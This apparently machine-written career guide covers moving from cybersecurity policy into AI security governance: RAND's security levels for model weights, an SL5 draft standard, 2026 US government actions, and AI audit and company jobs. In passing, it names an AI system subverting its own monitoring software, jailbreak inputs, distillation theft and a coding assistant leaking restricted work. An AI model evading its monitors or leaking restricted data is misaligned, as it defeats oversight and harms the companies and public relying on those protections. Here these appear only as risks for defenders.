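# Moving from cybersecurity policy to AI security governance

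## What the work is, and why cybersecurity policy people are advised to consider it

Cybersecurity policy is work on the rules, standards, strategies and partnerships that protect computer systems. The people who do it seldom secure the systems themselves. They write requirements for engineers elsewhere to meet, persuade companies to share what they know about attacks, and settle which agency handles what. AI security governance is a younger and much smaller field that works on similar rules, standards and checks to stop people from stealing, tampering with or misusing advanced AI systems. Since 2019, career advisers worried about AI risks have been trying to bring more security knowledge into that field, and they now advise people with a background in cybersecurity policy to consider it too.

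### What cybersecurity policy people do

In the United States, much of the drafting happens at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs cyber defence for most of the civilian federal government and gives security guidance to 16 critical-infrastructure sectors. CISA can issue a Binding Operational Directive, an order that every civilian agency must follow. One from 2026 gives agencies three days to deal with their highest-risk vulnerabilities, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical and policy experts in federal offices. Whoever drafts such an order must decide which flaws count as highest-risk, what agencies must do about them, and whether a department with old systems and few IT staff can meet the deadline.

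Other offices do more coordinating than drafting. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cybersecurity policy, has only a few dozen staff, though it reportedly led much of the writing of a 2026 executive order on AI and security. National Security Council (NSC) staff coordinate national-security policy across agencies for the president. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, studies state attackers and works with defence contractors and other companies to keep them out. Researchers in think tanks' cyber programmes do similar analysis from outside government, publishing reports and briefing officials.

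Some of these people also have technical security experience, which here means they have built, tested or defended computer systems themselves. Many do not, and a person can spend ten years negotiating incident-reporting rules without configuring a firewall. Most of the career advice depends on whether the reader has technical experience or only policy experience.

### Three kinds of AI security governance

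The first is protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The most valuable weights are at frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable models), such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Theft could be as sophisticated as inferring a chip's secrets from its indirect signals, or as simple as an employee copying files to a personal account, an example from 80,000 Hours' *AI security*. Engineers fix these weaknesses, while policy people work on the threat model (what a company is protecting, from whom, and how they might attack) and on how strong the defences should be. A 2024 RAND report provides a five-step scale for the strength of defences, SL1 to SL5. The organisation Security Level 5, for example, advertised on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*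 for a senior director to lead national-security partnerships and policy work on protecting frontier AI infrastructure from state attackers. The first duty listed was building trusted relationships across the US government.

Another kind of work is setting security requirements for AI companies and checking whether they meet them. Standards bodies and regulators write the requirements, and auditors, often private firms, inspect a company's security practices, its use of computing power and the capabilities of its models. The US government body closest to this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which evaluates AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The exact wording of a requirement matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* illustrates this with the US export rule of October 2022, which restricted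 AI chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but with one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold.

The third and broadest kind of work is national-security policy on AI. It includes export controls, intelligence on foreign AI programmes, government help for companies that state hackers target, and how rival countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. This policy changes quickly. Horizon reported that in mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular AI model, after previously using them mostly for chips and chipmaking equipment. Many of these jobs require a security clearance, which is the government's permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation.

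### How the advice developed, 2019 to 2026

The advice grew out of a hiring problem at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, which started looking in February 2018 for a full-time information security expert to help the organisations it funded. It was still looking in 2019, when two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser, published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) in a personal capacity. Senior security professionals had told them that the field was a "seller's market", with six- to seven-figure pay and more prestigious jobs than a small nonprofit could offer. So Zabel and Muehlhauser proposed that people who already cared about catastrophic risks and had a technical background could train in security on a strong industry team such as Google's, or perhaps at the NSA or its British counterpart GCHQ, and then move into work on reducing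 those risks.

They estimated current demand at roughly 3 to 15 people, thought it more likely than not that there would be more than 25 such roles within ten years, and called more than 75 "plausible". They also warned readers to switch only if they could accept not finding a directly relevant job for a couple of years. One reader commented that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

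A follow-up post on the same forum, written after the Lapsus$ hacking group broke into Nvidia, was more about the threat than about careers, which a further post was to cover. The post argued that states would probably target the companies building advanced AI, that ordinary corporate security would not stop them, and that those companies and their suppliers should build strong defences early because security is hard to add later. It was meant for people already working on AI safety and governance.

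In April 2023 the careers charity 80,000 Hours added information security to its list of priority paths. Its article *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gives reasons that are partly about AI and dangerous pathogens and partly about the labour market. Staff at AI companies had told the charity that security roles were important and hard to fill. Official projections showed employment of US security analysts growing by 35% from 2021 to 2031, and someone who never reached a high-impact employer would still have marketable skills. The advice was for anyone altruistically motivated with "some technical knack". Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* lists similar requirements for information security roles, either security expertise or a willingness to start in junior jobs, probably outside AI.

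The 2023 decision drew on a career review by Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote that security jobs in national agencies could supply the experience and contacts for work on national cybersecurity policy, and that setting and enforcing sensible policy "could be highly impactful". The review covers moving from security work into policy, but not a policy official's move to AI. Advice on US AI policy was developing separately. In its 2019 article *Working in US AI policy*, for example, 80,000 Hours urged a significant number of people to build expertise in the subject.

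Zabel and Muehlhauser had asked people worried about AI to learn security. By 2026, the 80,000 Hours review *AI security* was instead asking security professionals to learn about AI, and was labelled "Recommended for those with security experience".

These pieces are better read as one circle of people updating a view than as several parties arriving at it separately. Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours staff before publishing. An author of the follow-up post contributed to Bloomfield's review, and 80,000 Hours thanks Bloomfield, among others, in the 2026 review. According to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with him, Muehlhauser now leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, which is also 80,000 Hours' main funder.

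### The 2026 argument, step by step

The argument for moving into AI security governance starts from the claim that many of the worst outcomes from advanced AI begin with a security failure. 80,000 Hours describes scenarios in which a rogue state steals model weights and uses them for cyberattacks, terrorists bypass a model's safeguards and design a virus, an AI system quietly subverts the software meant to monitor it, or a major power trains a model in secret and sets off an arms race. "Security failure" here covers both an AI system acting against its operators and a treaty that nobody can verify. Such a broad definition makes the claim easy to accept but a weak guide to hiring, since the people who could prevent a theft and the people who could make a treaty verifiable may have very little training in common.

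Another reason is that security experience is scarce in AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, most leaders in the field know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, and they sometimes do not notice when they are reinventing an established security idea. This claim rests mostly on what people in the field have told the advisers, though it fits with Open Philanthropy's failed search and with what AI companies were reporting in 2023. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points to a shortage in government. Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, and the vast majority of US talent in AI security works outside government, whose hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring it in during a crisis.

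The third step in the argument is that AI context is quicker to learn than security. On this view, what a security professional needs to know about AI is mostly conceptual, and people can teach it to themselves or pick it up on the job. Security skill takes years to develop, and so does the "security mindset", the habit of looking at a system for the ways it could fail. Someone who already has both has learned the harder part and should start applying for jobs now.

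This seems right but incomplete. A discussion under Bloomfield's review suggests that "context" includes more than knowing how a model works. A reader asked why organisations with unusual worries couldn't just hire ordinary security professionals and explain the worries to them. The reply described a conversation with the security chief of a large technology company, who had recommended that AI start-ups buy cyber insurance. Insurance would protect the company's finances but would not help anyone harmed when a foreign state misused the stolen model. The security chief's first reaction to that objection was that nobody could sue the company over it anyway. A week of reading about neural networks would not have fixed this, because the security chief was used to asking how a breach would harm the company and needed to ask how it would harm everyone else.

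### Whether the argument covers policy experience

Most of the 2026 review is about technical security experience. 80,000 Hours tells readers they are well placed if they can do fast-paced security research or know how to "red-team complicated systems", which means attacking them on purpose to find weak points. It says the most acute shortages are in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Tom Milton, whose company Amodo Design builds prototype tools for checking how AI chips are being used, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on verification. The shortage there is of engineers, so a former ONCD official would not fill it.

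The third step of the argument also applies less well to policy people. It works for security engineers because they have already learned security, which is the slow part. A policy official without technical experience may have to learn both AI and a fair amount of security.

The official has done a different slow part, which is gaining government experience and contacts. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes prior government experience as a source of institutional knowledge and contacts that is hard to replace, and treats relationship-building as being as important as subject knowledge. It also warns that work demonstrating subject knowledge is often worth more than "a generic policy background". An official who can explain why a three-day patching deadline is feasible for one kind of system and unworkable for another has that knowledge, while one who only scheduled the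 meetings about it probably doesn't. People who have worked on state attackers may also have an edge over the security chief with the insurance policy, because harm to the public was the reason for their job.

In its *AI security* review, 80,000 Hours devotes three sentences to policy work. It says that the people shaping AI governance often lack deep security expertise, and that people who can translate between the technical facts of AI systems and the law meant to govern them are rare and valuable, especially for verifying compliance. The chip threshold of 2022 shows why such a person would be useful. But this is an argument for people who combine security knowledge with policy skill, and it offers rather little to someone who has only policy skill.

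The neighbouring reviews are more encouraging for policy people. For technical governance, 80,000 Hours names a quantitative background as the main prerequisite, but adds that even modest credentials go a long way in Washington and that being a "bridge" between technical and policy conversations is among the most useful skills. In its summary of a newer review, *AI safety in national security*, 80,000 Hours says that many roles need less technical skill than readers might expect, and that clear writing and the ability to brief busy people often matter more. The nearest thing in this literature to a direct request for something cybersecurity policy people do is in *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, a post about technical problems in protecting AI systems, which lists standards development, along with security engineering, among the four kinds of experience the work most lacks.

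Horizon takes the most generous view of people with expertise in only one relevant field. It argues that people who know both AI and a security field are extremely scarce, but that an expert in just one domain is "just as needed" if willing to learn the others quickly, partly because some agencies with large new duties have only a handful of staff working on AI. This view should be treated with some caution, because Horizon's own example is an AI expert who learns cybersecurity, the reverse of the move discussed here, and because Horizon was recruiting for a fellowship in the same post.

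Nick Reese made a similar move, from cyber policy analyst at the Department of Homeland Security to co-founder of an AI company. Reese had worked in offensive cyber operations before the policy job, but recalled in George Washington University's *Building Bridges Between Emerging Technologies and Policy* (2024) that expertise in one area did not necessarily carry over to another.

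## Working out which skills carry over: the example of protecting model weights

The easiest way to judge how much of a cybersecurity policy background carries over is to look at a specific piece of work, and the protection of model weights is the best documented. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, identifies who might steal a frontier model, how they would do it and what would stop them. Much of the report will be familiar to anyone who has helped write a federal security requirement.

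### How RAND built its five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including national-security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats, and compared their views with published evidence of real attacks. They began with the attackers, sorting operations into five classes by the people, time, money and access behind them. Each security level describes a system that should stop the class with the same number. The 2024 definitions look like this in outline:

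| Level | Operation it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders with less money but more access | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
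| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

Next the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access controls and going around them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways into data or networks (such as reading a machine's electrical emissions), physical entry, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and getting a spy hired. They included an attack if there was evidence that someone had used it, if most experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified that it had happened in secret.

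Experts then scored each attack for each class of attacker, from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5. The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation could succeed with that attack against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion because many experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the attacks. A defence first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it is meant to stop. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could miss them.

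SL1 is close to what any competent firm already has, including multifactor login, automatic screen locks, access logs and some security training for new staff.

At SL3 the company has to assume the attacker may already be inside. Staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also runs an insider-threat programme, sets up decoy systems to catch intruders, and hires an elite outside team to attack it, giving the team access to its designs and code. It must have two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

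SL5 calls for eight layers of security. When not in production use, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, under protection equivalent to the US rules for Top Secret compartmented information. Hardware comes from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that a company would probably need help from the national-security agencies to do so.

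### Drafting a requirement, step by step

Suppose an official has to draft a security requirement for a company whose next model would greatly help a foreign intelligence service with hacking.

Choosing which attacker to defend against is familiar cybersecurity policy work. The official considers who would want the model and how hard they would try, much as CISA might for a power grid. Criminals may want it, but the main worry is a foreign state, so the official chooses RAND's fourth class of attacker, which has 100 people working for a year and state advantages such as the power to intercept communications. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. RAND's scores assume a single operation, so a company that would probably withstand one attempt may not withstand several.

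The official then mostly has to look up the matching level, SL4, which is also familiar work. Picking the level becomes an AI question if the official wants the rule to cover future models automatically. Twelve companies have published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements they share. According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on AI companies' safety plans, Google DeepMind's policy recommended about SL4 once humans were basically no longer involved in AI research, and about SL3 for models slightly short of that. Someone who understands AI has to judge when a model has reached such a threshold.

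The official needs an engineer to help turn SL4's measures into checkable requirements, though not for every measure. For example, SL4 calls for a security team with the power to refuse compromises. An experienced official can make this checkable alone by requiring that the head of security has the authority to halt a training run, that only the board can overrule that decision, and that the company records every time the board does so.

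Another SL4 item is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and the official needs a number for it. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the draft allows 100 kilobytes a second to leave. Copying everything would take about 231 days, but an engineer might point out that a thief would settle for a compressed copy a quarter of the size, which would take 58 days. The attacker in this case has a year, so for even the compressed copy to take that long, the limit would have to drop to about 16 kilobytes a second, or fewer than 3,000 words of English text each second.

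That may be enough for an isolated research system, but a popular chatbot's customers would need far more. The official might therefore apply the strict limit to research copies and require closer monitoring of the servers that answer customers. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and put little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

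Estimating how much a security measure would hinder research takes AI knowledge above all. The most contested measure is a limit on the number of people who may read the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted it in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, argues for a small number in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If a company has 50 employees with full access and is 98% sure that each won't leak the weights, the chance that none of them does is about 36% (0.98^50), assuming their decisions are independent. With 20 employees it would be about 67%. Whether 20 is enough depends on what work researchers do and how much of it they could do through an interface that lets them run experiments without copying the model. Someone who has never worked with AI researchers will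 find it hard to judge whether a limit would block their work or only inconvenience them.

Choosing auditors is another task that a former cybersecurity official will find familiar. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so the official has to decide who audits. SL4 calls for testers who have experience with intelligence agencies, which limits the choice, and attackers would want to steal the auditors' findings. Former government officials may know better than most AI specialists which firms could do the work and what conflicts of interest to look for.

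The plan for a breach takes a familiar form, setting out whom the company must notify, how quickly, and who coordinates the response. The next steps depend on what the intruder got. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A company can close off that kind of access, but it can't recall copied weights. A good plan would treat these as separate emergencies and, if weights were stolen, would concentrate on warning the people the model could be used against.

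### Know-how, distillation and AI insiders

RAND's 2024 method works because weights are a large file that a company can keep in a few places. Much of what a rival would like to steal is harder to protect. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They are also so small that participants in the RAND workshop thought an overheard phone call could leak an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the design on which today's language models build.

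Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. Most come from the 2024 report, but six are specific to know-how, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and risks from former employees. The five insight security levels match the same five classes of attacker. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second level this is an informal need-to-know habit, and at the third there are formal compartments with codewords. By the fifth, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, and the company may need living quarters on site.

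People from the NSA or a defence ministry will recognise all this, but not everyone in cybersecurity policy will. In the study, experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought measures such as shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

Neither background prepares an official to judge which ideas deserve protection. Some give a company an advantage for only a few weeks, and a thief needs chips and engineers to use any of them. Restricting information to compartments also slows research. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US programmes would have prohibitive costs for AI companies, that government clearances were too slow for them, and that many of their technical staff were not US citizens. A former official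 who proposes the usual clearance system for an AI company should expect those objections.

Distillation is even less familiar. Someone sends a model many queries and trains another model on the answers, which copies some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. RAND listed it among the attacks in 2024. Companies also routinely distil their own models to make them cheaper to run, and someone distilling a rival's model may look much like a heavy customer. The SL3 benchmark limits how many queries one set of credentials can make, but an attacker can open more accounts. Writing a rule against distillation therefore means deciding which uses of a paid service count as theft. That is closer to fraud or trade-secrets policy than to keeping intruders out. By August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report covered its defences against distillation, according to rud.is's *Anthropic's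 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

An AI system can also be an insider threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted work to an employee without permission to see it. Insider-threat policy relies heavily on interviews, background checks and signed agreements, which don't work on a coding assistant.

### What the SL5 standard requires, and how far companies have got

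*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn the top level into requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, which is dated March 2026 and went online that May, covers only the things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

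The draft requires a network with no outside connections. Separate enclaves within that network hold the weights, and each enclave occupies a single building and has a physical limit on outgoing data. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers can't experiment there interactively. Two people must approve critical operations on protected models. Employees fall into five tiers of vetting, and all complete a private version of the form the US government uses for security clearances.

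For a cybersecurity policy official, the most encouraging part of the SL5 draft may be its format. The draft consists largely of 43 controls, all but one of them from SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, which NIST maintains and many federal officials have used. It adds guidance and fills in some of the blanks that the catalogue leaves. For example, one control requires double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses, and the draft specifies every entrance to the secure zone. Someone who has adapted the catalogue for a government department could do this kind of drafting on the first day.

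In other controls, the same format hides a much harder problem. When applied to AI, a control on "unsanctioned information" requires a company to detect poisoned training data and inputs written to break a model's safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A company could therefore comply fully and still let an attack through, and an official who didn't know the research might never realise it.

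The draft also leaves open some questions that policy people are well placed to work on, such as whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help, and whether it means much for a company's own security chief to certify its buildings.

No company publishes an independently verified level. In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. This was an informal personal estimate and is now a year and a half old. Company documents are not much firmer evidence. AI Lab Watch thought the measures OpenAI had published sounded like SL2 or slightly better. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes Anthropic's claim to be well protected against organised crime and corporate espionage. If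 the claim is right, Anthropic would be near SL3 on external attackers. Either way, an SL4 requirement would probably have been a large step up for most of these companies in 2025.

### Do the levels measure security or compliance?

People with experience of formal security schemes object that documents defining levels of this kind tend to treat security as enforcing a policy. A company can enforce its policy perfectly and still lose the weights if the policy didn't cover every way in. When the necessary measures are too painful, organisations often adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Officials who have spent years on compliance rules may be especially prone to these mistakes.

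RAND's approach answers this objection in principle, because it defines each level by the attacker who should fail and offers the list of measures only as a guide. In practice, this works better for the lower levels. A company can test SL3 fairly realistically by paying ten professionals to attack it for a few months. Nobody can stage a billion-dollar state attack as a test, so an SL5 certificate would rest largely on the list. RAND's experts also couldn't agree on what the list should contain at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

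The official with the SL4 requirement would probably do best to name the attacker in the text and make the company fail its audit if the testers reach the weights, no matter how many checklist items it has met.

The table below sorts the skills by how well they carried over in this example. The sorting is a judgement based on the RAND reports and the SL5 draft, because none of these documents is a study of people who have changed jobs.

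| Skill | Does it carry over? | What is different in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which attackers to plan for | Yes | Someone must judge what a stolen model could do |
| Drafting from standard control catalogues | Yes | Some controls have no reliable technical solution yet |
| Choosing auditors and avoiding conflicts of interest | Yes | Few testers have experience of both AI and state attackers |
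| Planning for breaches | In part | Nobody can recall or patch stolen weights |
| Vetting staff and dividing up secrets | In part | Companies hire worldwide, and research suffers when people can't share ideas |
| Estimating what a rule will cost | In part | The main cost is to research, which outsiders find hard to judge |
| Setting technical limits, such as data rates | No, unless the official has technical security experience | The right number depends on the model's size and use |
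| Understanding distillation, poisoned data and AI insiders | No | These have few close parallels in older cybersecurity rules |

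## Choosing between government, AI companies and think tanks

An official who can draft controls, choose auditors and plan for state attackers could do that work for the US government, a frontier AI company, an outside auditor or a think tank. The government is the hardest option to judge because responsibility for AI security kept moving between agencies during 2026.

### What the June order and memorandum assign

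President Trump signed two documents within a few days of each other in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about what AI models can do to computer systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers how the military and intelligence agencies buy, use and protect AI. Together they divide the work roughly like this:

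| Body | Under the order | Under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and sets priorities for patching them; shares the work on testing models | Helps coordinate a strategy on AI risk |
| NSA | Decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models" | Works with companies to protect their technology; helps write baseline security practices |
| CISA | Issues directives to civilian agencies; helps states, hospitals and utilities get security tools; shares the work on testing models | Not named, though its parent department has a coordinating part |
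| ONCD | Advises on most of the main tasks | Reviews the risk strategy before publication |
| CAISI | Not named; its parent agency, NIST, advises on testing | Not named |
| NSC | No task, though CISA must consult the national security adviser on its directives | The adviser reviews the risk strategy |

A covered frontier model is one whose hacking ability passes a threshold based on classified tests. Its developer may give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Developers don't have to take part, and the order rules out using it as compulsory licensing. The officials running the scheme therefore need to be good at persuading companies to cooperate, which is familiar work for many people from CISA.

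The NSA now looks like the most relevant agency for protecting model weights. NSPM-11 directed the NSA's AI Security Center, together with the defence and energy departments and the director of national intelligence, to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, which meant by early October. The partnerships can include sharing intelligence on attackers, testing defences together, securing data centres and helping to vet staff. The help with vetting could help resolve the SL5 draft's open question about private vetting. The drawback for a career is that much of the work is secret, so someone who leaves can't show a later employer the classified threat assessments they wrote.

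Treasury is a riskier choice. The clearinghouse would suit someone who has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws, and Treasury already has an office that shares threat information with banks. But Horizon noted in mid-2026 that the department had done very little AI policy work six months earlier, and that it was unclear which office would lead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. An applicant should ask who would fund the post and for how long.

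CAISI's position is also unsettled. Some observers were surprised that neither document mentioned it, given the testing it already did. OpenAI and others pushed for a civilian agency to keep the testing work, and Horizon reported that the Commerce Department had become more central again within weeks.

### CISA is hiring, but the White House task force left it out

CISA has many duties under the order and fewer people to carry them out. By mid-2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. On October 4 the president announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). CISA has had no visible part in it. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that without CISA the group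 could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure.

CISA is recruiting again. According to Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance procedures in November, and the agency planned at least 600 more hires. These openings matter more than a seat on the task force to someone who wants a government job soon, but they matter less to someone who wants to influence how AI companies protect their models, because CISA's main powers are over civilian agencies' own systems. It is also unclear what the new staff will work on. Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, the nominee for director, avoided questions about this in November, as Geller reported in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (2026).

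ONCD has shrunk too, and its director, Sean Cairncross, has left. Jay Clayton, already director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, is acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms a successor. Working close to Clayton's staff could therefore give an official a lot of influence for now, though a confirmation vote could change that. A candidate would be sensible to ask, before accepting an offer, which parts of the job are set by statute or written order and which depend on the current boss.

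### How much auditing work the accord creates

On September 29 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
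- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding.

On December 3, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

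The number of jobs is probably small. If each company built an internal team of ten and its auditor assigned another ten people, the total would be 120, and many of those posts would go to AI researchers and experienced auditors. The work is also a little further from cybersecurity policy than the word "auditor" suggests. The controls Mascellino describes cover what models do, including helping with cyber, biological and chemical attacks and accessing systems they shouldn't, but not theft of the weights. A company could apparently satisfy the accord without an outside check on whether its defences would stop a foreign intelligence service.

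There is still work in it for policy people, because so much is undefined. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also argues that good audits need two kinds of people, technical evaluators who understand how models behave and assurance professionals who know how to test governance and controls. A former cybersecurity official has a much better chance at the second kind of job. (In advertisements for it, "CISA" often means Certified Information Systems Auditor, a professional certificate, and not the agency.)

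Some of the hiring may go through small research organisations. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire, and presented this as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

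METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post it published. Under such terms, an evaluator may do excellent work and still be unable to publish a finding that is awkward for the company. Someone who has negotiated information-sharing agreements between government and industry could help get better terms, such as a fixed period for the company to object and a narrow list of allowed reasons.

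Working for an evaluator also carries political risk. Critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of this career advice, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. An evaluator might therefore value a former federal official from outside the movement, but that official should consider how a future administration would view the job.

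### What AI companies ask for

The closest match to a cybersecurity policy background is Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber*, a Washington job that the company was advertising in May 2026 at $295,000 to $345,000 a year. Even the bottom of that range is about one and a half times the maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale, which is just under $200,000. The post may have closed since.

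The person hired would be Anthropic's main contact for senior cyber officials, regulators and allied governments, and would turn its research on models' hacking abilities into policy proposals. They would also help shape the company's own rules on misuse and on disclosing software flaws. The listed duties do not include protecting Anthropic's model weights. Someone who wants to do that would do better to look for jobs in the company's security organisation, where technical experience is likely to count for more.

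For a senior job that consists largely of dealing with governments, Anthropic prefers candidates with at least ten years in cybersecurity policy and direct experience at CISA, ONCD, the NSC, the NSA or a similar institution. It also prefers, but does not require, experience in security operations. The technical requirement is interest and experience in some complicated subject, ideally AI, although cryptography or even fusion power would count. A person can therefore meet the minimum requirements without ever having defended a network. This is the best evidence so far that AI employers value policy experience in itself, though only for a senior job of this kind.

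The clearance requirement is stricter. Candidates must hold a TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to the most closely restricted secrets, or have held one within the last two years. An official with fifteen years of experience who left government three years ago would not meet this minimum requirement. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, but a company can't simply waive a clearance if the job involves classified briefings. Officials thinking of leaving may want to find out how long their clearance will stay usable.

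Anthropic has also advertised a government-compliance role that does not require experience of AI compliance. Such work usually involves getting a company's products approved for federal use. The main approval scheme, FedRAMP, uses the same SP 800-53 catalogue of controls as the SL5 draft, so a mid-career official who has taken systems through federal authorisation would already know much of the job. The role offers less influence over AI policy than the cyber lead's job, but it doesn't require a decade of senior contacts and would teach someone how an AI company's systems work.

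OpenAI also recruits for government-facing cyber roles. At any AI company, a job with both "government" and "cyber" in its title may be in policy, compliance, security or sales, and the team it reports to is usually the best clue. Listed pay can be misleading because it may include more than salary, as with Anthropic's ranges for sales jobs, which include expected commission.

Employers may hire people who don't meet the requirements in their job advertisements. A company may ask for ten years at the NSC, for example, and then hire a congressional aide with four years' experience. An applicant would learn more from talking to two or three people who hold similar jobs than from reading another twenty listings.

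### Whether company work speeds up AI development

Some people who worry about AI won't work for a frontier AI company. They are concerned that good security and good relations with Washington help the company win contracts and raise money, which it then spends on building more capable models sooner. The Anthropic advertisement gives some support to this concern, because the cyber lead would promote the use of frontier AI by cyber defenders and work closely with the team that sells to the public sector.

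One reason to take a job at an AI company anyway is to help prevent the theft of model weights. A state that steals them catches up at once, and the developer may then hurry to regain its lead, so preventing theft removes one cause of racing. Strong security can also slow a company's own research. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies still make most of the important decisions. An employee may be able to get a control adopted before the company releases a model, while an outsider might never learn that it was missing.

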